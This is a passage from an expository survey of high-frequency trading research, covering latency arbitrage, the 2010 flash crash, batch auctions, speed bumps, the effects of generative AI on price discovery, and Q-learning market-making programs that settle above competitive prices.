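The evidence so far is for fast traders as one group. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, sorts traders by reaction time, using records of futures on the Euro STOXX 50 share index from January to August 2025. Orders that arrived within a microsecond (a millionth of a second) of a trade counted as ultra-fast. Such speed requires special chips that can apply only simple rules, such as buying if the price passes a threshold. Orders that took one to ten microseconds counted as fast, because software can run a forecasting model in that time. Everyone else was far slower, typically taking more than a tenth of a second.

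For each order, Taibi and colleagues compared the price at the moment of reaction with the price 15 seconds later, to see whether the market had been moving towards the later price or away from it. Fast traders had the best median score. Ultra-fast traders were about six times as active but scored no better than slow ones. The researchers conclude that ultra-fast traders mostly exploit their place in the queue and add little information.

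This result needs some caution because the method treats every order as a reaction to the latest trade, so a slow trader's order that happens to land just after an unrelated trade counts as ultra-fast. The researchers estimated the chance of this at 0.04 percent, but they assumed that events are spread evenly over the day, whereas trading comes in bursts.

There is other evidence that the benefits of speed run out. The University of Illinois' *High-frequency stock trading of little value to investors, public* reports that finance professor Mao Ye found that speeding up trading from microseconds to nanoseconds increased cancelled orders and brought little of value. This result is part of the case that the race for speed is wasteful.

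Albert Menkveld and Ion Lucas Saru studied the same futures contract from 2013 to 2023, and VU Amsterdam's *Fast trading crowds out investors, but improves the market* (2026) summarises their findings. They separated traders who react immediately to news from "value traders", who research what the market is worth and trade patiently on that research. The fast traders displaced some of the patient ones. Trading became cheaper, because a news trader can use an advantage only once and market makers see it in the order flow immediately, whereas a patient trader hides for hours, like the insider in Kyle's model. Prices stayed as accurate as before, which is a weaker result than the claim that speed improves them. The faster reaction to news may have offset the loss of some research.

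### A head start of a few seconds

The strongest doubt about this evidence is that fast traders save so little time. In the Nasdaq data, their market orders predicted price changes over only the next three or four seconds, while other traders' market orders predicted changes over eight or nine seconds. Much of the HFT firms' information was also public. They traded on moves in the whole market and on imbalances in the order book, for instance by buying when few shares were on offer, because prices tend to rise after such a shortage.

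Brogaard and colleagues raise the objection that if the information would have reached everyone a few seconds later anyway, the gain to society may be small, or even negative after counting slower investors' losses to adverse selection. They answer that somebody has to process public data before prices can reflect it, and it is unclear who would do so without HFT firms. This is a fair reply for information that takes work to extract from thousands of changing quotes, but a much weaker one for a published number that every trader reads in the same way.

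The findings conflict on the effect of high-frequency trading (HFT) when economic news is published. IR Impact's *HFT limits opportunities for other investors on breaking news* (2014) reports a study by George Jiang, Ingrid Lo and Giorgio Valente in which HFT improved price efficiency in quiet periods but had a negative overall effect around major news. Fast market orders hit the quotes of traders who reacted more slowly, which made the market less liquid.

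Brogaard and colleagues found the same kind of trading around 209 economic announcements, with HFT firms' market orders buying on good news and selling on bad. But the firms' resting limit orders took the other side in larger amounts, so the firms supplied liquidity overall. Their market orders did not push prices too far, since prices in all three size groups kept moving in the direction of those orders between two and ten seconds after the news. The two studies agree that slow quotes lose money when news arrives, but differ on whether fast traders make up for it.

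### The flash crash

Critics also argue that fast traders supply liquidity only while it is safe to do so. The Nasdaq evidence is fairly reassuring. On the most volatile tenth of days, HFT firms' market orders in large stocks had about three times their usual effect on the lasting price, and the firms traded more strongly against temporary pricing errors. Their limit orders filled 44 percent of the volume in these stocks, compared with 42 percent on other days. In medium-sized stocks the share fell slightly, from 19 to 18 percent. However, the data end in December 2009, five months before the flash crash.

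On 6 May 2010, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more. By 2:45 it had sold 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back where it had started.

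Many individual shares and funds were hit harder. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. No news about American companies could explain such a fall and recovery within about half an hour, so prices were plainly far from value.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used the regulator's record of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, including the accounts on both sides. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they looked for those that traded all day while keeping only small positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a normal day, as market makers.

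The fast traders' holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. Both groups bought as the price fell, but their combined maximum was less than a tenth of the size of the selling program. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought, and the price fell considerably further. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

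Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula would have a market maker behave this way when prices are volatile. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the second-by-second relation between the fast traders' positions and the price was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, while the relation for market makers changed. On all four days the fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, which is consistent with their trading against slower traders' stale quotes.

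The evidence therefore shows that programs which correct small errors on small positions won't stop a large seller from pushing the price down, and may add to the fall when they reach their position limits. It doesn't support claims that fast traders abandoned their usual behaviour or started the crash. Hendershott added that traders who fear being caught with stale quotes may cancel them all at once, but he thought faulty market data and uncoordinated trading halts that day made it impossible to identify the source of the illiquidity.

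Markets usually absorb smaller shocks easily. Conrad and colleagues examined about 8.8 million bursts of automated buying or selling in 2010 and 2011, each of at least 10,000 shares. Variance ratios and trading costs were almost the same in the five minutes after a burst as in the five minutes before. But at 57 dollars a share, a burst of 10,000 shares is worth 570,000 dollars, far less than the 1.9 billion dollars' worth of futures that the program of 6 May sold in 13 minutes.

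## The view that the race for speed is wasteful

Fast traders bring some news into prices a few seconds early, and they spend heavily to beat one another to it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed this spending on exchanges handling requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Even when many firms learn the same public news at the same instant, one firm's request arrives first, and that firm profits from a quote that its owner has not had time to change. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between an event and a firm's response.

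### A race that somebody must win

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market maker loses money to traders who know more than it does, but latency arbitrage costs it money even when nobody knows more. Suppose everyone knows that a share is worth $100.00, and five equally fast firms trade it. One of them makes the market, bidding $99.99 and asking $100.01. On average, nine ordinary investors arrive between pieces of news. Each pays the market maker a cent by trading at its quotes, so it collects 9 cents.

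Then news raises the value to 100.10, and all five firms see it at once. The market maker sends a message to cancel its ask, while the other four send orders to buy at 100.01, a practice traders call sniping. Each message is equally likely to reach the exchange first. The market maker cancels in time with probability 1/5, and with probability 4/5 it sells a share for 9 cents less than its value. With N equally fast firms, it loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N.

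The expected loss is 7.2 cents, so the market maker keeps 1.8 of its 9 cents. Each sniper has one chance in five of gaining 9 cents, which is also worth 1.8 cents, so no firm wants to change roles. If the market maker had quoted only 0.9 cents either side of the value, it would have kept 0.8 cents and would have been better off as a sniper. If it had quoted 1.1 cents either side, a sniper could have gained by undercutting it.

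Let h be half the spread, in cents. The market maker's income from investors has to cover its expected loss to snipers plus the profit it gives up by not sniping:

9h = ((N − 1)/N) × (10 − h) + (1/N) × (10 − h) = 10 − h

N cancels, so h is 1 cent whether there are two fast firms or twenty. Investors pay 9 cents in spreads for each piece of news, and the fast firms split the 9 cents.

If one sniper buys a connection that makes it a microsecond faster, at a cost of 1 cent per piece of news, it wins every race and earns 8 cents instead of 1.8. The others have to buy the same connection or stop winning. Once they all have it, each wins one race in five again but earns a cent less per piece of news. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. The prize doesn't shrink as firms get faster, because one of them is always first, and the price reaches 100.10 whether or not they buy the connection.

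Semi-strong efficiency rules out profits from public news, so in this respect prices are inefficient for a few microseconds after each piece of news. The same market can be efficient by Fama's weaker standard, which allows for the cost of trading on information. If firms spend all their winnings on speed, nobody earns an excess profit, even though the whole 9 cents is wasted.

### Counting races in London

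When a firm tries to snipe a quote and arrives too late, the exchange sends it an error message. Ordinary order book records omit these failed attempts because they contain only the messages that changed the book, so they don't show races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the error messages to identify the firms that lost races. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority required the London Stock Exchange to provide every message about the shares in the FTSE 350 index. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a microsecond.

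The researchers counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- Either all of them tried to trade, or some tried to trade and others to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message came too soon to be a reply to the first.

To apply the last condition, they added 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction time of any trader in the data, to the time the exchange took to answer the first message. The resulting window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

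The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. By chance alone, two messages of the kind that make up a race would arrive within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the first message to arrive lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races in the average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 percent of its trading volume.

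Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the won races and 87 percent of the lost races. The average race in a large company's shares was worth about half a tick, or 2 pounds, judged by the mid-price ten seconds later. About a fifth of races showed a loss after one second, so the signals that triggered them were less certain than the news in the model.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, and to 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. Aquilina and colleagues call this the latency arbitrage tax. Investors outside races traded on average a little over 3 basis points away from the mid-price, so the tax was about 17 percent of what they paid for immediate trading. In the theory, ending the races would reduce that cost by the same percentage. Race profits at the same rate on all the world's stock exchanges would be about 5 billion dollars a year.

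These figures depend a good deal on how close together the messages have to be:

| Window for a race | Races per large share per day | Share of all volume in races | Implied fall in the cost of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main method (about 200 on average) | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

The shortest window implies 2.3 billion dollars a year, and the longest implies 8.4 billion. A longer window catches races between firms with unequal equipment, but also starts to count firms that were acting on different information. The global figure applies British rates to countries such as the United States, where the same share trades in many more places, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

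### How much of this is waste?

One reply is that the cost per trade is tiny. Someone who buys 10,000 pounds' worth of shares pays about 53 pence towards the races. Aquilina and colleagues agree that households saving for retirement need not worry about this, but they point to large investors, who pay about 53,000 pounds for every billion pounds they trade.

The 5 billion dollars is the total prize, which may differ from the amount wasted. Society loses only what firms spend on winning, because any part of the prize they keep as profit is a transfer from investors to traders. In the model, competition pushes this spending up towards the prize, but exchange messages don't record how much firms actually spent. Six firms won most of the races, so they may well have kept a good part of the money.

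Another reply is that speed protects market makers, since a fast one can withdraw a stale quote before others trade against it and can therefore quote a narrower spread. Autoquoting narrowed spreads when it was introduced in New York, which supports this. But if all N firms become faster by the same amount, the market maker still loses the race to withdraw its quote with probability (N − 1)/N.

The London message data suggest that speed helped firms trade against standing quotes more than it helped market makers cancel them. The six leading firms tried to cancel in about 35 percent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. But cancellations won only a tenth of the races and saved market makers an average of 0.01 basis points, out of a spread of 3.27. In races, the six firms did 80 percent of the trading against standing quotes but supplied only 42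 percent of those quotes. The cancellation figures probably understate how much speed protected market makers, because a market maker that cancels before anyone else has reacted leaves no failed message, so no race is counted.

Competition between fast firms may also hurt other traders, although economists normally expect competition to lower prices. Breckenfelder studied Swedish data from 2009 and 2010 in *Competition among high-frequency traders, and market quality*, a paper first issued by the European Central Bank. Le Moign (2024) reports in *Securing Passive Liquidity* that the paper associates competition between fast traders with 11 percent more short-term speculation, spreads 5 percent wider and a price impact 23 percent larger. In the simple model, the spread is the same for two firms as for twenty, so the model can explain these results only if the race starts when the first rival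 arrives. The data also come from one small market at an early stage of high-frequency trading, so the percentages may not apply to today's markets.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues would end the race by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the orders that arrive during each interval and trades them at the single price at which supply meets demand. If the orders at that price exceed the available quantity, it divides the quantity among them regardless of which came first.

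This protects the market maker in two ways, as Budish, Lee and Shim (2020) explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. First, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel its quote. If the interval is a tenth of a second and the market maker is a millisecond slower than the snipers, they can trade on its old quote only when news arrives in the last millisecond, which is 1 percent of the news. Second, even then, the four snipers have to bid against one another for its share, which pushes the price up to the new value of about 100.10.

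Batching does not remove ordinary adverse selection. Suppose that for each piece of public news in the example, a single trader learns another piece privately. In a continuous market the market maker breaks even when 9h = 2 × (10 − h), so the spread is 3.6 cents. With batch auctions it loses money only on the private news, and the spread falls to 2 cents. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), the economists Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman say that collecting orders before matching them also raises the gains from trade.

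Exchanges have little reason to make the change because they earn money from the race by renting out space next to their own computers and selling fast data feeds. Budish, Lee and Shim argue that this income explains why exchanges keep continuous trading. An exchange that switched might attract investors, but its rivals could copy it, and then none of them could earn money by selling speed. The firms that win most races also profit from continuous trading.

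### What batching did to prices

The main objection to batch auctions is that they delay price discovery. News that arrives just after one auction can't affect a trade until the next. Aldridge cites a model by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu in which the best frequency of trading is far higher than the frequency of news when news comes at unpredictable times, because traders otherwise can't respond promptly. This is a good argument against holding an auction every few minutes but a much weaker one against holding ten a second, since London shares had about one race a minute and 600 auctions would take place in that time.

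The best test comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange held an auction about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Aldridge reports a 2026 study by Lee and others in which liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while the efficiency of large companies' prices barely changed. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in shares of the smaller companies lost more than before.

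*Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by the large market-making firm Citadel Securities, examined the same switch. The Trade, a trade publication, reports that the firm found narrower spreads, steadier prices and more trading. Citadel Securities does much of its business in continuous markets, but its findings point in the same direction as those of Lee and others. Adverse selection also rose substantially after the switch, as Budish and colleagues would predict, but a fall in other trading costs offset part of the increase.

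The Taiwanese evidence shows that auctions every five seconds are too slow for smaller shares. It is much weaker evidence about auctions every tenth of a second, which would come fifty times as often. The switch also happened during the pandemic, when volatility was unusually high everywhere. In earlier years Taiwan had shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, which Aldridge describes as having mixed effects on price efficiency and favourable effects on overall market quality.

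Europe already has venues that hold frequent auctions alongside continuous trading, and their business grew between 2022 and 2025, according to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026). We can learn little about price discovery from them, because the European regulator ESMA found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of their orders took their price from other markets and about 80 percent of their trades happened at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Their users avoid the race for speed but rely on prices from a market where it continues.

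*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* also counts forced waiting and uncertain execution as drawbacks of batching. Traders wait half the interval on average, so the wait was 2.5 seconds in the old Taiwanese system and would be a twentieth of a second in the proposal by Budish and colleagues. Auctions can be too frequent, however. In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020), shorter intervals make it more likely that only one sniper reaches a given auction and keeps the whole profit because no one bids against it. In that case, faster traders improve liquidity, because more of them arrive in time to compete.

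### Speed bumps and the sale of priority

Some exchanges keep continuous trading and slow down certain orders instead. Since June 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex has delayed orders that would trade immediately, but not quotes or cancellations. The delay is 3 milliseconds for French share options. It gives market makers a head start in every race to change or cancel an outdated quote before someone trades against it.

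Le Moign compared French share options on Eurex and Euronext during 2019. After Eurex introduced its speed bump, fast traders appeared less active there. Quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9 percent, but the spreads that traders actually paid fell by only 0.6 percent. For options available on both exchanges, quoted spreads narrowed by 8.5 percent on Eurex and by 7.2 percent on Euronext, which had no speed bump. Competition between the exchanges might explain why spreads also narrowed on Euronext, but so might something else that affected both. Options traded only on Eurex are a cleaner test, and for these the number of fast traders fell while liquidity did not change. The French regulator, the AMF, found more contracts on offer at the best prices and no significant change in trading volume.

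The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, and Le Moign cites a study by Edwin Hu in which spreads there fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha imposed a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds but exempted traders who paid a fee and placed large enough orders, and spreads rose by 0.6 basis points. Delaying everyone equally does not change who wins a race. In a model by Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican, an equal delay leaves spending on speed unchanged, whereas a delay for snipers alone cuts it by about 20 percent.

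*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines a third remedy, in which a venue sells priority to the highest bidder. Blockchains are convenient for studying this because racing traders submit the same order many times, which leaves a public record of their effort. With an auction, traders pay the venue for priority and have less reason to spend on equipment. This addresses the waste but not the tax on market makers, because whoever buys priority can still use it to snipe their quotes.

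## The view that fast trading discourages the search for information

Researching a company takes time and money, and investors who do it must recover the cost by trading before the price catches up with what they know. Fast trading programs may leave them less time or take some of their profit, which would discourage research. Prices would then respond to known facts more quickly but reflect fewer facts, and anyone who studied prices only over seconds and minutes would miss the loss.

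### Why some inefficiency has to remain

The argument goes back to a paradox in Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices could not reflect what it would have found. But if nobody else did research, a trader who did could make a good profit. Neither situation can last, so prices have to stay wrong by enough to cover the cost of research.

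In their model, traders can learn one part of an asset's payout in advance at a cost c, and nobody can learn the rest. Traders who don't pay can still learn from the price, because a high price suggests that those who did pay are buying. But the price also moves with random changes in the supply of the asset, which hide the researchers' orders much as noise trading does in Kyle's model. As more traders do research, the price gives away more of what they know and their advantage shrinks. Their number settles where doing research and relying on the price are equally good:

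e^(ac) · √( Var(payout | research) / Var(payout | price) ) = 1

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk. The two variances measure the uncertainty that remains for someone who has done the research and for someone who has only seen the price. Research is worthwhile when the left side is below 1. If the price revealed everything, the two variances would be equal, and the left side would be above 1 however little the research cost.

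Suppose research can remove half of the variance in the payout and a is 0.001 per dollar. The condition then gives these results:

| Cost of research | Share of the researchers' information that the price reveals |
|---|---|
| $50 | 89% |
| $100 | 78% |
| $200 | 51% |
| $300 | 18% |
| $350 | none, because nobody does research |

More noise does not change these figures. It hides the researchers' trades better, which attracts just enough new researchers to keep the price as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz also expected little trading in markets where prices reveal nearly everything, since traders with the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

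### Taking the researcher's profit

Anything that cuts the profit from research discourages it, much as a higher cost would. Large investors split their orders into small pieces to hide them, but a program that spots the pattern can buy the same shares before the investor has finished, which raises the price of the rest. A market-making program can also screen incoming orders and avoid trading with anyone who seems well informed. Lee and Watts (2018) recount in *Tick Size Tolls* that Stiglitz argued in 2014 that better price discovery over nanoseconds comes at the expense of how well prices reflect fundamentals.

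In the earlier example of Kyle's model, an insider who spent 4,000 on research made 5,000 on average. If programs that detected her orders took a quarter of that, she would have 3,750 left, less than the research cost, and would not do it. The typical error in the price would then stay at 10 instead of falling to 7.1. Trading would also become cheaper, because market makers would no longer lose money to her.

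### Cheap data and early trading

The economists Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault argue that cheap data can discourage research even if nobody detects anyone's orders. According to *Speed Acquisition*, a theoretical paper on investors who buy both speed and information, Dugast and Foucault's point is that early price discovery can crowd out the more precise research that would have come later.

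Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or 120, so its price starts at 110. A trader who researches it carefully learns the value and earns 10 a share. Then cheap data become available that point to the right value three times out of four. Traders who buy the data immediately move the price to 115 or 105, which is 7.5 from the true value on average. The researcher trades later and can now earn only that 7.5 a share. If her research costs 8 a share, she gives it up and the price never reaches the true value, so the cheap data make the final price less accurate even though they make the early price more accurate.

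In the model of *Speed Acquisition*, prices can become less accurate even if everyone does as much research as before. Investors decide how much to spend on information and whether to pay for speed, which lets them trade in an early round instead of a late one. Each round has its own noise traders, and the accuracy it adds to the price is proportional to the square of the combined precision of the investors who trade in it. Suppose the gain in accuracy is 1 when all investors trade in the same round. If half of them pay to trade early, each round adds only a quarter, so the total gain falls to one half. If everyone buys speed, they all trade in the same round again and the gain returns to 1.

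Cheaper information can make this splitting worse. When all investors learn more, the early ones leave less profit for the late ones, so under some conditions more investors pay to be early. Rules that make companies disclose more could then make prices less accurate in the long run. The effect depends on each of the two rounds having as much noise trading as a single round would.

### What investors know before the announcement

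If investors have researched a company, much of the price change should come before its quarterly earnings announcement. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used this to measure how much they had found out. His "jump ratio" is a share's return in the few days around the announcement divided by its return over about a month that ends with those same days, so a higher ratio means that investors knew less beforehand. If a share rises 10 percent over the month and 4 percentage points of that rise come at the announcement, the ratio is 0.4.

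Weller's data covered 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock in one quarter). Prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading, and the shortfall appeared up to a month before the earnings announcement.

Algorithms may simply trade more in shares that few people research. To deal with this, Weller relied on American share prices moving in one-cent steps, however high the price. A cent is 0.1 percent of a 10-dollar share but only 0.01 percent of a 100-dollar share, and algorithms trade more when the step is small relative to the price, so he used a share's earlier price to predict how much algorithms would trade it. This works only if the price level has no other connection with how much investors know, which is hard to verify.

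Lee and Watts had better evidence, because American regulators had changed the step for companies chosen at random. From October 2016, shares in 1,200 companies worth at most 3 billion dollars traded with a minimum step of five cents for two years, while shares in about 1,400 similar companies kept the one-cent step. A wider step makes it more expensive for a program to jump ahead of other orders and gives it fewer stale quotes to exploit. Algorithmic trading fell by about 11 percent in the shares with the wider step.

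Lee and Watts found four signs of more research in those companies:

- Share prices before an announcement better anticipated whether earnings would be surprisingly good or bad.
- The companies' pages in EDGAR, the SEC's online archive of company filings, had more visits in the days before announcements.
- The jump ratio fell.
- Share prices moved less in step with the market index, which some economists take to mean that they reflect more about the individual company.

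Prices did not take longer to settle after the announcement, so the extra research on these companies does not seem to have come with slower price adjustment. The abstract of the published article, on Watts's website (2021), lists the other three results but not the jump ratio. The experiment therefore supports Weller's general claim more clearly than it supports his particular measure.

Randomisation shows that the wider step caused the changes, but not that it did so by reducing algorithmic trading. The wider step also increased spreads by about 24 basis points and cut trading volume by 18 percent. Wider spreads should by themselves make research less profitable, so the increase in research is more striking, but they also cost investors a lot. The results apply to small companies, for which liquidity is already a problem.

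### Investors who hide well

If algorithms were taking the researchers' profits, those profits should have shrunk as algorithms spread. Garriott and Riordan (2020) tested this in *Trading on Long-Term Information*, a Bank of Canada paper, using trading records for 307 shares on the Toronto Stock Exchange from 2005 to 2015. They defined informed investors as accounts that had repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports, and short-term traders as those whose orders predicted the price change over the next five seconds.

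The informed investors' total profits around the surprising reports grew steadily to 3 billion Canadian dollars. Their trading stayed at around five billion shares a quarter after the financial crisis. The short-term traders' results got worse. Garriott and Riordan also found no relation between short-term trading and the jump ratio, even when they used Weller's method of predicting trading from the earlier share price.

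The informed investors seem to have been hard to detect. They spread their purchases and sales over weeks, placed more than half of their orders as limit orders and traded most when uninformed trading was most erratic. Within the day, prices tended to fall when they bought and rise when they sold, so their buying did not push the price up as an insider's does in Kyle's model. The short-term traders often lost to them by selling before good reports and buying before bad ones.

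Part of this result follows from the method. Garriott and Riordan chose accounts that had traded in the right direction, so these accounts were bound to look profitable, although not necessarily at a constant rate. As a check, they looked at smaller earnings surprises, which they had not used to choose the accounts, and the accounts traded in the right direction 64 percent of the time. The data don't measure how much research investors did, and an investor who had given up research would not appear among the successful accounts.

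Toronto prices also reflected little of what these investors knew. About 80 percent of the price change came in the week of a surprising report and the week after it. Garriott and Riordan suggest that Weller's result may arise because informed investors hide skilfully, which is easier when they have short-term traders to trade with. If so, a program that detected and copied informed orders would make prices more accurate by amplifying the effect of those orders.

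This is an important objection to the claim that a researcher's profit and an informative price go together. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, researchers profit only because the price conceals part of what they know, so high profits are weak evidence that prices are informative. But the objection does not explain the American experiment, where companies with less algorithmic trading also had more visits to their filings. The Toronto shares were liquid members of the main Canadian index, while the experiment covered small companies. Researchers may find it easier to hide their trades in large shares, so programs may discourage research mainly where there is little other trading.

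### Whether generative AI adds information to prices

Programs such as ChatGPT can read a long company report in seconds, which makes one kind of research much cheaper. In the example from Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cutting the cost of information from 200 to 100 dollars raises the share that the price reflects from 51 to 78 percent. But if Dugast and Foucault are right, the effect on prices depends on which information becomes cheaper.

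Such programs have plenty of public information to add. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used language models whose knowledge stopped at a fixed date. What the models had absorbed from public text was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what market valuations at the time reflected. The link was stronger for companies that many analysts followed. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that investors were paying attention but found it hard to combine facts scattered across many documents.

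Traders seem to have started using language models to trade on news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4's reading of headlines predicted share returns, and that the profit from trading on it fell as more people adopted language models. The decline is consistent with prices absorbing the information sooner.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared trading during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 with normal trading. Trading volume fell during the outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 10 percent, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at about 6 percent. The fall began about half an hour into an outage and was larger among institutions than among individual investors. Trades also moved prices less and returns varied less, which Cheng and colleagues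 read as a sign that informed trading had fallen. They found that trading with the help of generative AI made prices more informative in the long run.

He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied individual investors during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. Prices again reacted less to trades and volatility fell, but He attributes this to a pause in overreaction. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by individuals preceded further price falls over the next several minutes, and the falls reversed within about three days. A lasting fall would have suggested that the sellers knew something. Prices did not reverse after heavy buying, so the evidence for overreaction comes only from selling. Both explanations may be right, since He studied only individuals and the effect that Cheng and colleagues found was strongest among institutions.

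The gains may also shrink as more people use the same tools. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* describes a theoretical market where language models improve traders' information but also make their mistakes more alike. It also uses ChatGPT outages to estimate how much each company's shares depend on the program, and finds that the gains in efficiency peaked around October 2023, about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. The peak came after the last of the eight outages that Cheng and colleagues studied. Cheng told Lee that the improvement rested on a relatively small number of users and might not last once everybody used ChatGPT.

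Making reading easier also doesn't guarantee better judgement. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined reports by financial analysts after the data provider FactSet added generative AI to its service in 2023. The reports drew on 26 percent more distinct sources, but forecasts became relatively less accurate when the analysts had a lot to process. A machine-learning program did not get worse with the same information, which suggests that the analysts were limited by their attention.

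The closest test of Dugast and Foucault's argument comes from Huang and You (2026), who studied mutual funds that adopted AI. The funds gathered more information about companies' near future and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices became more informative about near-term earnings and less so about long-term fundamentals. The results persisted when Huang and You used instrumental variables and quasi-experiments to account for other ways in which funds that adopt AI may differ from the rest. Shimao's simulated market had a similar trade-off between public records and private news.

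## The view that self-learning algorithms stop short of competitive prices

Investors' information reaches prices through their trades with market makers, and most models assume that competition keeps market makers' quotes at the break-even level. This assumption is doubtful when the market makers are programs that learn their quotes by trial and error. In simulated markets, such programs cut their prices for a while and then stop well above the competitive quote. Learning programs that trade on private information also tend to limit their trading, which leaves prices further from value.

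### How a program learns what to charge

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple method on which more elaborate ones build. The program keeps a number for each price it can charge, called a Q-value, which is its running estimate of the profit that price earns per client. After it charges a price a and earns a profit π, it changes only the Q-value for that price:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · π

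The learning rate α is the weight on the newest result. Suppose α is 0.01 and the Q-value for a price of 5 is 0.30. If the next client buys and the program earns 5, the Q-value rises to 0.347. If she walks away, it falls to 0.297.

The program usually charges the price with the highest Q-value, but it learns about the others only by trying them. With client number t, it therefore picks a price at random with probability

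ε(t) = e^(−βt)

If β is 0.00008, the program experiments on almost every client at first, 45 percent of clients around the 10,000th, 2 percent around the 50,000th and one in 3,000 around the 100,000th. It runs about 12,500 experiments in total. Programmers let the rate fall because experiments cost money and yield less information once the estimates are good.

### Two programs and a million clients

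Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had two such programs compete to sell a share, with these values of α and β. The share is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Each client knows this value, but her private reasons for wanting or not wanting the share change what it is worth to her by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. Both programs set an ask, and she buys at the lower one if the share is worth at least that much to her. If the asks are equal, the programs split the sale. Each program then receives only its own profit as feedback, and the next round has a new client and a new share.

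This exposes the programs to adverse selection. At an ask of 5, 42 percent of clients buy when the share is worth 4, but only 16 percent when it is worth 0. The competitive ask is 2.68, which is 0.68 above the share's average value of 2. The programs have no information about any of this, including the existence of a rival. Each chooses among 139 prices from 1.1 to 14.9. The Q-values start between 3 and 6, above the average profit from any price, so that the programs try every price.

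Colliard and colleagues ran this market 1,000 times with a million clients each. In every run the two programs settled on the same price, always above the competitive price of 2.68. The average was 4.97 and the most common price was 4.60. The average price fell over roughly the first 20,000 clients and then hardly moved. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes such prices as almost twice the competitive level. The gap is larger for the markup over the share's average value, which averaged 2.97, more than four times the competitive 0.68.

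Each program could have earned more by slightly undercutting the other. When both charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average, but one that charged 4.90 would win every sale and earn 0.59.

The programs did learn to allow for adverse selection. To show this, Colliard and colleagues ran a second market where the client's valuation followed the same distribution but was unrelated to the share's value. Clients bought as often as before at any given price, but their purchases revealed nothing about that value. The programs charged less in this market, as they should, but their profit per sale was higher. Competition would have pushed the ask down to 2, leaving no profit.

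The programs also charged more when clients' private reasons for trading varied more. Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts the opposite, because a purchase is then weaker evidence of the asset's value, so the competitive quote falls.

### Why the undercutting stops

Colliard and colleagues attribute these results to noise. A program observes only the profit from each client, which varies widely, and never the average profit at a given price. For example, a program that charges 4.90 when its rival charges 5 earns nothing from most clients, 0.90 from some and 4.90 from a few.

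If single results have a standard deviation of s, the average of n results has a standard error of s/√n. A gain of g therefore equals its standard error after

n = (s/g)²

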